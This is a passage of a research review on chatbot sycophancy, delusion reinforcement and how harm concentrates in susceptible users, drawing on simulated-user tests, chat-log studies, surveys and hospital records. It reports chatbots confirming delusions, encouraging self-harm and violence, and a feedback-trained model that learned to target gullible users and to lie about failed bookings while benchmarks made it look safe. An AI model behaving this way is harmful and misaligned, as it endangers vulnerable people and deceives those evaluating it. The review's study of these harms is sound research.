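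With 350 earlier messages added to the conversation history, the AI failed to discourage self-harm in 41% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30%.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, used a single invented user to study how conversation history affects chatbots' replies. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. Five other chatbots then received all of that conversation, the first 50 turns or none of it, followed by a test message, such as one about stopping psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as suggesting outside help.

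| Chatbot | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |

The chatbots' risk scores differed more when the chatbots were given more of the conversation history. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with the full history, while GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer. Testing only opening messages would have made GPT-4o look moderately cautious.

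The result for GPT-5.2 Instant seems to conflict with Moore and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour with longer histories. However, the two studies used different models and different histories. Lee's delusion is unmistakable by the end of his conversation, which may prompt a cautious model to intervene, whereas the extra messages from a real chat may contain fewer warning signs. Neither study tested this explanation.

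Neither study compares different types of user. All 18 people in DelusionEval had reported harm, and Lee is a single character. Nicholls and colleagues could extend their design by keeping Lee's conversation the same and changing his background, so that any change in the replies would come from his background.

### How an average hides a targeted minority

The clearest evidence that a model can learn to single out a type of user comes from a 2024 experiment by Williams and colleagues. They trained a chatbot on simulated users' ratings, and it learned to encourage destructive behaviour in the 2% of users who gave good ratings for it. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they were independent. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement in response to cues that had accompanied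 good ratings for it, although nothing in training labelled anyone as a target. The effect persisted when the descriptions did not call the users gullible.

This would barely change an average over a representative set of users. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to 3% of test users before training. If training makes it harmful to all of the vulnerable 2% and changes nothing else, the rate rises to about 5%. In a test with 200 users, chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. Standard benchmarks are even less likely to detect the problem, because their messages aren't written as if from a particular user, so the cue that triggers the harmful behaviour may never appear.

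Two common remedies did not solve the problem. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This hardly reduced the harm in therapy-like conversations, but it improved the model's benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a judge model to remove harmful examples often worked better, but in a travel-booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking instead.

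SIM-VAIL and *Lost in Delusion* later found that released models also respond differently to different users. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in 2026 that a short user profile increases inappropriate agreement. None of these studies traces the differences to training on user feedback, so it remains unclear whether the process that Williams and colleagues demonstrated has happened in a commercial product.

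The personalisation finding also means that researchers who show the chatbot a profile should compare its replies to Ana's profile with its replies to one of the same length for Ed. If they compared replies to Ana's profile with replies made without one, they might mistake the effect of having any profile for an effect of her suggestibility. They should report the results for Ana and Ed separately instead of averaging them.

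### How realistic simulated users are

Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 doctors rate exchanges from SIM-VAIL. The doctors considered 80% of the simulated users' messages broadly plausible or genuine and only 1% clearly artificial. When two doctors rated the same chatbot reply for concerning behaviour, they agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41), slightly less than a doctor and the judge model did (0.49). Only ten of the 27 doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. However, a psychiatrist on the research team rated a third of the conversations, and those ratings agreed well with the judge model's.

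Simulated users can write messages that are individually plausible but, as a group, still behave unlike real users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared about 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones on the same tasks, using seven simulators. One was UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, including some from a source that also supplied data for the comparison. The other six were general models given either a generic persona ("a human user") or a detailed one, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. The last column of the table measures how much simulated and real users differed in the kinds of personal information they disclosed, where 0 is a perfect match.

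| Source of the user's messages | Words per conversation | Mismatch in disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 0 |
| UserLM | 90 | 23 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic persona | 418 | 50 |
| GPT-4o mini, detailed persona | 524 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed persona | 2,102 | 92 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 309 | 58 |
| Gemma 3, detailed persona | 412 | 89 |

Simulated users generally disclosed more than real ones and gave the chatbot much more positive feedback. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are.

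Detailed personas made disclosure less realistic for all three general models, a particular problem for tests of vulnerability, which depend on such personas. A simulated Ana may announce in her first message that she doubts her own memory, while the real Ana would probably only describe the quarrel. In the experiments by Kempermann and colleagues, disclosure made the answers safer, so personas that disclose too much could make a chatbot look safer than it is. A model like the one Williams and colleagues trained would instead look more harmful than it is, because the extra cues would trigger the harmful behaviour. However, most of the real conversations that Liu and colleagues used were about everyday tasks such as job applications, and people in a crisis may disclose more.

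The choice of model to play the user could also affect the results. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) checked this using 500 scenarios in which a simulated user presses for a preferred answer over five messages. The chatbots it tested, which are newer than those in the other tests, failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios, with GPT-6 Astra at 27% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 49%. These rates were stable across three user simulators, but failures to acknowledge the user's feelings, which FIGS scores separately to avoid penalising empathy, became more common with stronger simulators.

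The stable rates support comparisons between chatbots. They are weaker evidence that the simulators are realistic, because all three could differ from real people in the same way.

### Whether a simulated person can be suggestible

None of these checks establishes whether simulated users are suggestible in the way that people are. Their scores on the Gudjonsson scale would be hard to compare with human norms. People accept misleading questions partly because they have forgotten the story, but a language model normally has the whole story in its input. If a model with Ana's persona scored 11, that would mainly show that it had followed an instruction to act suggestible.

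Repeating an experiment whose human results are known would be more informative. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, for instance, simulated participants would need to reproduce the wide spread of changes in confidence as well as the average, because the spread is needed to tell whether harm falls on a few people. The puzzle would also need changing, in case the published results were in the model's training data.

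Even a good match would not settle the main question, because researchers have no trial data on real suggestible users to compare with the simulated ones.

Tests with simulated users measure how a chatbot treats a type of user, but not how that user responds. Suppose that in a test, a chatbot endorses Ana's suspicions in six replies out of ten and Ed's in three. Ed could still be at greater risk. If each endorsement raised Ana's confidence by 1 point and Ed's by 3, she would end up 6 points more confident and he would end up 9. The test measures how often the chatbot endorses each user's suspicions, but only research with people can measure how much each endorsement raises their confidence.

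## Records, surveys and clinical cases from real use

Companies keep records of real conversations, researchers survey users, and doctors write up patients whose illness involved a chatbot. These sources include the vulnerable people missing from trials. But nobody assigned these people to a chatbot at random, so their distress could be a result of using it or the reason they turned to it.

### Vulnerable users in Claude's conversations

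*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to assess 1.5 million conversations between Claude and its users from one week in December 2025. A small model removed conversations that posed little risk, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on several scales from none to severe. One scale, "reality distortion potential", measured how far a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. Leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected counted as mild, and confirming a delusion or inventing information counted as severe.

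About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) received a severe rating. In some of these, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to users who thought relatives or intelligence services were stalking them. Among conversations rated moderate or severe, sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude distorted reality. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

The study also rated whether users were handing over their moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for at least one of the three risks, compared with less than 1% of those on software. The rate generally rose with the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude, dependence on it and deference to its authority. If this pattern is real, the users least able to cope with bad replies are more likely to get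 them.

The same model rated the user's vulnerability and the conversation's risk from the same transcript, which can make the two seem more closely related than they are. A user who writes that the government is following him provides evidence for both ratings. Claude can confirm a delusion only if the user has one, so the definition of severe distortion partly depends on the user being vulnerable. The judge model may also rate an ordinary reply more harshly when the transcript shows that the user is in distress.

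Because severe ratings are so rare, even a few misreadings could create a strong apparent link between vulnerability and distortion. At the reported rates, 1.5 million conversations would include 5,000 with a severely vulnerable user and 1,140 with severe distortion. If the two were unrelated, only about 4 conversations would have both. If the judge mistook 100 role-playing games for real life and gave each of them both severe ratings, severe distortion would seem about 27 times as common among severely vulnerable users as among everyone else.

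Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the judge's ratings were within one level of people's. But the scales have only four levels, and good agreement on each scale doesn't show whether errors on two scales tend to occur together. It would be better to rate vulnerability from a user's earlier conversations and have a different judge rate the current conversation.

The study also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Among conversations with at least a moderate risk rating, signs of actual harm were more common when users deferred to Claude or felt attached to it. This could be evidence that these users are more susceptible, which fits the case of Carla, who thinks computers are impartial. But people who are attached to a chatbot probably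 also tell it more about what happened next, which would make harm to them easier to see.

The figures count conversations, so the study can't measure what share of the harm falls on a small share of users. The 1,140 severe conversations could come from 1,140 users or from 50 who came back every day. The study also has little information about what users believed before the chat. In the most common pattern, users sought the distortion and built on it, and most patterns grew more extreme as the conversation went on. This suggests that many users already held a belief that Claude then strengthened.

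### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts users instead of conversations. The table gives its estimates for ChatGPT.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

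The suicide figure for messages is broader than the one for users because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people.

These estimates describe how many potentially vulnerable people use ChatGPT. They do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since some people in any large population have psychosis or suicidal thoughts. To find out whether these problems are more common among ChatGPT users, OpenAI would need to know how common they are among similar people who don't use it.

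Classifier errors could also account for much of the 0.07%. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If the true rate were 0.02% and the classifier caught every case but also wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 of the other users, it would flag 0.07% of users, and about 70% of those flags would be false alarms. Missed cases would lower the estimate.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 29 million if they were different people each week. The actual number is presumably somewhere in between, and OpenAI could narrow the range by following accounts over time.

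OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesired replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but it did not publish the rate before or after the update, so how much sycophancy these users received is unclear. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its estimates might change significantly and that later measurements might not be comparable. It has since replaced the models those estimates describe.

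### Inside delusional conversations

Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote to people who came to harm, which the company totals leave out. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (a separate paper from the DelusionEval test), Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and journalists referred others. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions.

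A language model checked each message for 28 features. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and claims or hints that the chatbot was sentient in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots gave grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

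The paper gives the overall share of sycophantic chatbot messages as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures are too high by the standards of the interview research, because they include replies that merely summarise what the user said. These summaries made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages, and many may have been neutral reflections.

These 19 people used chatbots very heavily, averaging about 20,600 messages each, including the chatbot's. After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues note that such messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

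The study has no comparison group, so it can't show which of these features are unusual. If people who used ChatGPT just as heavily without becoming delusional received as much flattery, the 19 participants were probably more susceptible or had something else going on in their lives. If the unharmed users received much less, the chatbot's behaviour would be the more likely explanation. The researchers had demographic details for only four participants and did not assess anyone's mental health before the conversations.

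### Who influenced whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* uses the order of messages in chat logs to estimate how users and chatbots influenced each other. In its statistical model, each delusional message makes later delusional messages more likely, and the effect fades with every turn. The model estimates separately how much each side responds to the other and to its own earlier messages. A version in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the data much worse.

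Users' influence on chatbots was strong but brief, halving in about half a turn. Chatbots' influence on users was weaker at first but took almost twice as long to halve, and on average it multiplied the odds that a user's message would be delusional by about 1.5. Chatbots' influence on their own later replies was the largest effect, multiplying the odds of a delusional reply by about 3. A chatbot that has endorsed a delusion tends to keep endorsing it, so a user can receive many endorsements without asking for agreement each time.

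The statistical model could overestimate how much the user and the chatbot influence each other, because one message can precede another without causing it. For example, if a user starts a discussion of faster-than-light travel, both may write delusional messages for as long as the topic lasts. Adjusting for each side's earlier messages reduces this problem, but the model has no measure of the topic, or of sleep, drugs and other events in the user's life.

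The analysis also gives a rare estimate of how much susceptibility varies. The chatbot's immediate effect on users averaged 1.25 on the model's scale, with a standard deviation of 0.62 between people. A user one standard deviation above the average was about three times as responsive as one the same distance below it. The paper describes this variation as small compared with the variation in users' effect on chatbots, but it is slightly larger when each is measured relative to its own average. Both figures are weak evidence about chatbot users in general because the sample was only 19 people, all of them delusional.

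### Whether people at risk use chatbots more

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) has the comparison group that the log studies lack. In July 2025, Buck and Maheux surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25, whether or not they had used AI or come to harm, and analysed responses from 952 of them. They divided these respondents into elevated-risk and low-risk groups using a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences, such as faint hallucinations or odd beliefs, and the distress these caused. A high score is a reason for a clinical assessment but is not a diagnosis.

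The table compares people who had used AI and were at elevated risk (241) with those at low risk (605). An odds ratio divides one group's odds of doing something by the other's, so 1 means no difference.

| Answer | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 |
| Starts six or more conversations a day | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 |
| Used one on the day of the survey | 42.7% | 30.5% | 1.70 |
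| Typical session longer than 30 minutes | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 |
| Sees AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% | 2.52 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in session length. People at elevated risk made up 28% of AI users but 47% of those who used chatbots several times a day. This is good evidence that people at elevated risk use chatbots more often and so may be exposed to more sycophancy, though the survey did not measure how sycophantic the replies were.

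Buck and Maheux found no difference between the groups in whether they had ever used AI, but 89% of the sample had, which left little room for a difference. The survey collected data only once, so it can't show whether symptoms led to heavier use or the reverse. Loneliness could also cause both. Among the motives for using AI, emotional support had the strongest correlation with symptoms (0.33), which suggests that at least some people turned to chatbots because they were already struggling.

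People at elevated risk were also much more likely to report delusion-like experiences involving AI. For example, 17.0% agreed that AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them, compared with 3.1% of the low-risk group. This is weak evidence that chatbots reinforce delusions, because someone already suspicious of other people will tend to score high on the risk questionnaire and agree with statements like this one, even if AI has had no effect on them.

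*How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, a survey by the research organisation Collective Intelligence Project, tested 1,055 people in several countries for how prone they were to delusions. Those with higher scores were more likely to ask AI to validate beliefs that people around them had dismissed (a correlation of 0.37). They also used chatbots more compulsively (0.45) and more often hid the extent of their use from family and therapists (0.42). The results suggest that vulnerable people are drawn to agreement and may have fewer people to contradict what the chatbot says.

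However, the same people were more likely to feel patronised by the AI's support (0.39) and suspicious of it (0.365). They may want validation but distrust it when they get it. They may also simply agree with more of the statements they are given, as can happen with the suggestibility questionnaires, so researchers should compare their answers with chat records.

In the CIP survey, 44.5% of users said AI made them more certain of important beliefs, and 4.8% said it made them doubt those beliefs. For social media, the figures were 38.5% and 13.9%. People may be poor judges of what changed their minds, and the overall percentages do not show whether the most delusion-prone users gained the most certainty.

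Some people seek affirmation because it helps them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed discussions by 54,014 users of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support. Other users warned that such people were the most likely to become dependent. Forum posters are not a representative sample, and many of the warnings were about people other than the poster. Still, a developer that removed all affirmation could take away support from some of the people it meant to protect.

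### Patients in hospital records

Hospital records include clinicians' judgments, which surveys and chat logs lack. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for patients whose psychosis involved AI (*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, 2026). Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 28 of 215,712 mental health patients (0.013%) had psychosis linked to chatbot use between December 2022 and April 2026.

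The true number is probably higher, because a chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient mentions it or a doctor asks. The percentage also understates the risk to chatbot users, since the 215,712 patients include people who never used one. People who became ill but did not seek treatment there are not counted.

According to the preprint version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the researchers read the notes of 73 patients with psychosis whose records mentioned AI and divided the patients into three groups. The table also gives the share of each group having their first psychotic episode. The 18% comes from Lee (2026), *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean summary of the study.

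| Group | Patients | First episode |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 28 | 61% |
| Ordinary chatbot use | 17 | 18% |
| Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 29% |

Of the 20 first-episode patients with recorded chatbot use, 17 had psychosis linked to that use, compared with 11 of the 25 other patients who used chatbots. This could mean the same conversations do more damage when psychosis is just beginning, which would be a difference in susceptibility.

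First-episode patients could be over-represented for other reasons. They are often young and may use chatbots more. Doctors may also look harder for a recent trigger in a first episode of psychosis than in a patient who has relapsed for years, and so discover more of the first-episode cases. To calculate how over-represented first-episode patients are, researchers would need to ask every patient with psychosis about chatbot use, including those whose notes don't mention it.

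Patients having a first episode may already have had symptoms before using the chatbot. The researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, had set off new ones in only three, and was mainly the subject of the delusion in another six. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are vulnerable to AI because "they are hungry for answers". On this account, their symptoms drew them to the chatbot, which then harmed them.

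Of the study's 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o, which was known for sycophancy, in May 2024. The months since then make up 57% of the time the study covers, so about 16 cases would have fallen in them if cases had arrived at a steady rate. The excess could be due to GPT-4o, but more people were using chatbots by then and more doctors had heard of the problem.

A Danish study searched the records of a whole regional psychiatric service, which held nearly 54,000 patients according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Moore and colleagues report that 38 of them had notes indicating possible harm from a chatbot. That is about 0.07%, five times the Vanderbilt figure, but it covers any harm to mental health, not only psychosis. OpenAI's figure is also 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence because OpenAI counted signs of illness in a week, not harm.

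Some psychiatrists doubt that the problem is widespread. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, expected a wave of patients after reading the news reports, but it never came, according to Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). This is compatible with the Vanderbilt results, which amount to fewer than one recorded case a month across a large medical centre, a rate low enough that an individual doctor could easily miss the harm.

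### Individual case reports

Case reports can test the claim that chatbots harm only people with a history of mental illness, though they can't show how common a harm is. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He started using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then turned to it for personal problems. Over eight weeks he became manic and convinced that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. He was admitted to a psychiatric ward. Seven months after discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

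A screening question about past illness would have missed him, as it would have missed the accountant Eugene Torres. His doctors found no drug use or physical illness that could explain the episode, but the case doesn't prove that ChatGPT made him ill. Serious mental illness often first appears at his age, and mania can make people talk more and sleep less, so the intense use may have been partly an early symptom.

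In other cases, causes besides the chatbot are more obvious. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania it attributes to drugs. The chatbot seemed to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Even if it did not help start the illness, it could have worsened the consequences by discouraging him from accepting treatment. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether a chatbot caused a 26-year-old's first psychosis or worsened one that had already begun. It suggests that doctors should watch for users who are immersed in a sycophantic chatbot and treat it as godlike.

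To separate these possibilities, researchers need to know when the symptoms began and what the chatbot was writing at the time. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study by the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. If the medical notes show symptoms before any heavy use, the chatbot can't have started the illness. If heavy use came first, the chatbot is a possible cause, but the researchers would still need to compare the patient's logs with those of similar people who used chatbots as heavily and stayed well.

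## How to estimate harm concentrated in susceptible users

Without a trial that compares suggestible users with everyone else, evaluators have to combine several kinds of study to estimate the harm. The method below uses standard tools from epidemiology and drug trials, but it is not an established protocol, and nobody appears to have applied it to a chatbot. The numbers in the worked example are invented.

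### Adding up harm by group

The evaluator divides users into groups, multiplies four terms for each group, and adds up the results (Σ means "add up over all the groups"):

total harm = number of users × Σ (share of users × dose × effect per unit of dose × severity)

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and the harm is cutting off a close relative because of a false belief. The dose is how many more unsupported confirmations a user receives each week from the sycophantic model than they would from a stated comparison model.

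| | Highly susceptible users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 5% | 95% |
| Dose (extra confirmations a week) | 20 | 10 |
| Added yearly risk per weekly confirmation | 0.2 points | 0.01 points |
| Added yearly risk (dose × effect) | 4% | 0.1% |
| Severity | 1 | 1 |
| Users harmed | 2,000 | 950 |

Sycophancy harms 2,950 people, and 68% of them belong to the small group of highly susceptible users. The average added risk is 0.295%, or one user in 339. This average doesn't match the risk in either group, which is one in 25 for highly susceptible users and one in 1,000 for the rest.

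Ignoring the groups would also give the wrong total. The average user receives 10.5 extra confirmations a week, and the average effect of each is 0.0195 points. Multiplying these averages gives about 2,050 people harmed, which is too low because the most susceptible users also receive the most extra confirmations.

Severity is 1 for everyone here, so the total is a count of people. If losing a relative were twice as bad for susceptible users, perhaps because they have fewer other people to turn to, their share of the harm would rise to 81%. These weights are partly value judgments, so evaluators should publish the unweighted count as well.

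### Which studies supply the terms

| Term | Where it could come from |
|---|---|
| Share of users | A suggestibility test given to a random sample of real users |
| Dose | Coded chat logs from the same users |
| Effect per unit of dose | Randomised trials with several levels of sycophancy |
| Severity | Follow-up interviews and medical records |

Researchers have to measure dose and susceptibility in the same people. In the example, susceptible users have 40 times the added risk of others, but a trial that gave everyone the same dose would find only a 20-fold difference, because the remaining factor of two comes from heavier exposure. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that heavy use can't serve as a proxy for susceptibility. Its experiment also found no difference between people who called AI flattery a major concern and people who did not (p = 0.91), so asking users whether they are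 wary of it may not help identify who is susceptible.

"Effect per unit of dose" assumes that doubling the dose doubles the harm, which may be false. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes adjusting a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, self-disclosing and keen to form a bond. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. Attachment peaked with the second most relationship-seeking version, so a straight line through the results would have overstated the effect of the highest dose. When a trial finds a curve like this, the evaluator should replace "dose × effect per unit" with the effect measured at each group's actual dose.

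How long people use a model also matters. Four weeks with a relationship-seeking version raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points out of 100, compared with a relationship-avoiding one. In a parallel trial, a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The adjustment that made the model relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic, and the trial could not separate the two, so these results don't measure the effect of sycophancy alone.

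### Recruiting enough susceptible people

Suppose researchers recruit 800 users at random, assign half to each model, and let them use it as they like for a year. About 40 will be highly susceptible, 20 with each model. On average, the sycophantic model will harm 0.8 of its 20 susceptible users and 0.4 of its 380 others, or about one person in all. There is a 30% chance that it will harm nobody. If none of the 20 susceptible users is harmed, the result is compatible with an added risk of up to 14% for such users.

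In stratified sampling, researchers decide in advance how many people to recruit from each group. If they can identify susceptible people perfectly and recruit 400 of them and 400 others, the sycophantic model will harm about 8 of its 200 susceptible users. The chance of seeing no cases among them then falls from 44% to 0.03%.

The raw average from this trial would be far too high, at 2.05%, because half the participants are susceptible instead of 5%. Reweighting corrects it by giving each group its true share:

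0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.295%

The design also helps measure milder outcomes. If ratings varied as much as in the live study by Cheng and colleagues, the smallest extra effect the trial would probably detect in the susceptible group would fall from 1.5 points to 0.6 on the seven-point scale. But the overall average would be less precise, with a standard error about a third larger, because only 400 people now represent 95% of users.

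Drug trials already use this approach. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (FDA, 2019), describes trials that set separate sample sizes for patients with and without a marker that may predict their response. The FDA also allows trials that recruit only patients with the marker, but warns that these overstate the effect in an unselected population. According to the guidance, the less certain researchers are about the marker, the stronger the reason to include people without it. Suggestibility scores are an uncertain marker, so a trial of high scorers alone would be a poor first choice.

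### When the scale makes mistakes

Researchers can't identify susceptible people perfectly. Suppose their scale flags 70% of highly susceptible people (a sensitivity of 0.7) but also wrongly flags 10% of the others (a specificity of 0.9).

| | Users | Highly susceptible | Harmed | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 130,000 | 35,000 (27%) | 1,495 | 1.15% |
| Not flagged | 870,000 | 15,000 (1.7%) | 1,455 | 0.17% |

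Nearly three-quarters of the flagged users are not susceptible, because 10% of the very large non-susceptible group is more people than 70% of the small susceptible group. Misclassification makes the true 40-fold difference in added risk look like a 7-fold difference. Flagged users seem to bear about 51% of the harm, although the susceptible group bears 68%.

If the researchers know the sensitivity and specificity, they can undo this with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive and explain:

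true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

1. The scale flags 13% of users, so the true size of the group is (0.13 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 5%.
2. The same formula works for harm. Flagged users bear 50.7% of it, so the susceptible group's true share is (0.507 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 68%.
3. That is 2,000 of the 2,950 people harmed, out of a group of 50,000, which gives an added risk of 4%. For everyone else it is 950 out of 950,000, or 0.1%.

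The second step assumes susceptible people the scale misses face the same risk as those it identifies. If the scale mostly misses milder cases, the correction is too large.

Small errors in the inputs can change the estimates a lot. If the true specificity were 0.88 instead of 0.9, the same data would imply a susceptible group of 1.7% with an added risk of 11.4% rather than 4%, though the group's share of the harm would barely change, at 67%. If sensitivity were 0.6, the group's added risk would stay at 4%, but its share of the harm would rise to 81%. Uncertainty about specificity therefore mostly affects estimates of how many people are susceptible and how much risk each faces, while uncertainty about sensitivity mostly affects estimates of how concentrated the harm is.

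Edwards and colleagues give an example of how uncertain a correction can be. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the study that supplied the specificity estimate included only 32 people without HIV.

Unlike HIV, susceptibility to sycophancy has no laboratory test to check against, so researchers would have to choose plausible values for sensitivity and specificity and show how the answer changes. For example, *First-line opioid agonist treatment as prevention*, a study of people who inject drugs, drew both values at random from plausible ranges 10,000 times, redid the analysis each time, and reported the spread of results. As another check, *Evaluating sensitivity to classification uncertainty in latent subgroup effect analyses* proposes recalculating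 the effect using only people whose group membership is more certain. For suggestibility, that would mean people who score well above or below the cut-off.

Researchers who keep the full range of scores can avoid a cut-off, but measurement error still weakens the trend. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) proves that, when the errors are random:

observed trend = true trend × reliability

The Gudjonsson scale has a reliability of 0.78, so an effect that grows by 0.10 points per point on the scale appears to grow by only 0.078. Dividing by 0.78 recovers the true figure. This correction fails if errors in the scores depend on which chatbot participants used, as they might if participants took the test after the conversation.

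No correction restores the statistical power lost to misclassification. *Subgroup analysis of treatment effects for misclassified biomarkers with time-to-event data* (2017) simulated drug trials with 500 patients. The chance of detecting a difference between subgroups fell from 99% with a perfect test to 68% when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.8. In the chatbot example, 400 flagged recruits would include only about 108 highly susceptible people, though that is still far more than the 40 expected without screening. Finding 400 flagged people would require screening about 3,100, at a cost of roughly $12,300 if each 20-minute session costs $4.

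### Why nobody can observe the effect on one person

It would be better to measure sycophancy's effect on each user and not rely on groups at all. For Ana, that effect is:

her outcome with the sycophantic model − her outcome with the comparison model

Ana can live through this month only once, with one of the two models, so we can observe only one of these outcomes. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

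The users who end up worst off aren't necessarily the ones most susceptible to sycophancy. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* uses a simulated trial to show how easily patients on a drug can be sorted into "responders" and "non-responders", even though outcomes in the placebo group vary too. Likewise, some users of a sycophantic chatbot would have fallen out with their families without it.

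Comparing the spread of outcomes with each chatbot is more informative, because an effect that varies between people usually changes the spread. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* made this comparison across published trials and found that in most of them the treatment either reduced the spread or hardly changed it. But the check is weak when harm falls on very few people. Suppose 2% of users lose 50 points of wellbeing, the rest lose nothing, and wellbeing normally has a standard deviation of 20. The standard deviation rises only to about 21.2, which a trial of 800 people could easily miss.

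A repeated crossover gets closer to individual effects. Each participant uses both chatbots more than once, in random order. Using each only once is not enough, as *Submitted for Your Consideration* explains, because a difference between Ana's two weeks could come from the chatbot or from something else that happened to her. With two pairs of weeks, researchers can check whether the difference recurs. If sycophancy raises Ana's confidence by 8 points in the first pair and 7 in the second, and Ed's by 1 and then 2, the two probably do respond differently. Across all participants, and provided that chance disturbances in the two pairs are unrelated:

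variance of true individual effects = covariance of the first and second differences

*The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* used this design to test blood pressure drugs. Each patient took four drugs, one at a time, and then repeated two of them.

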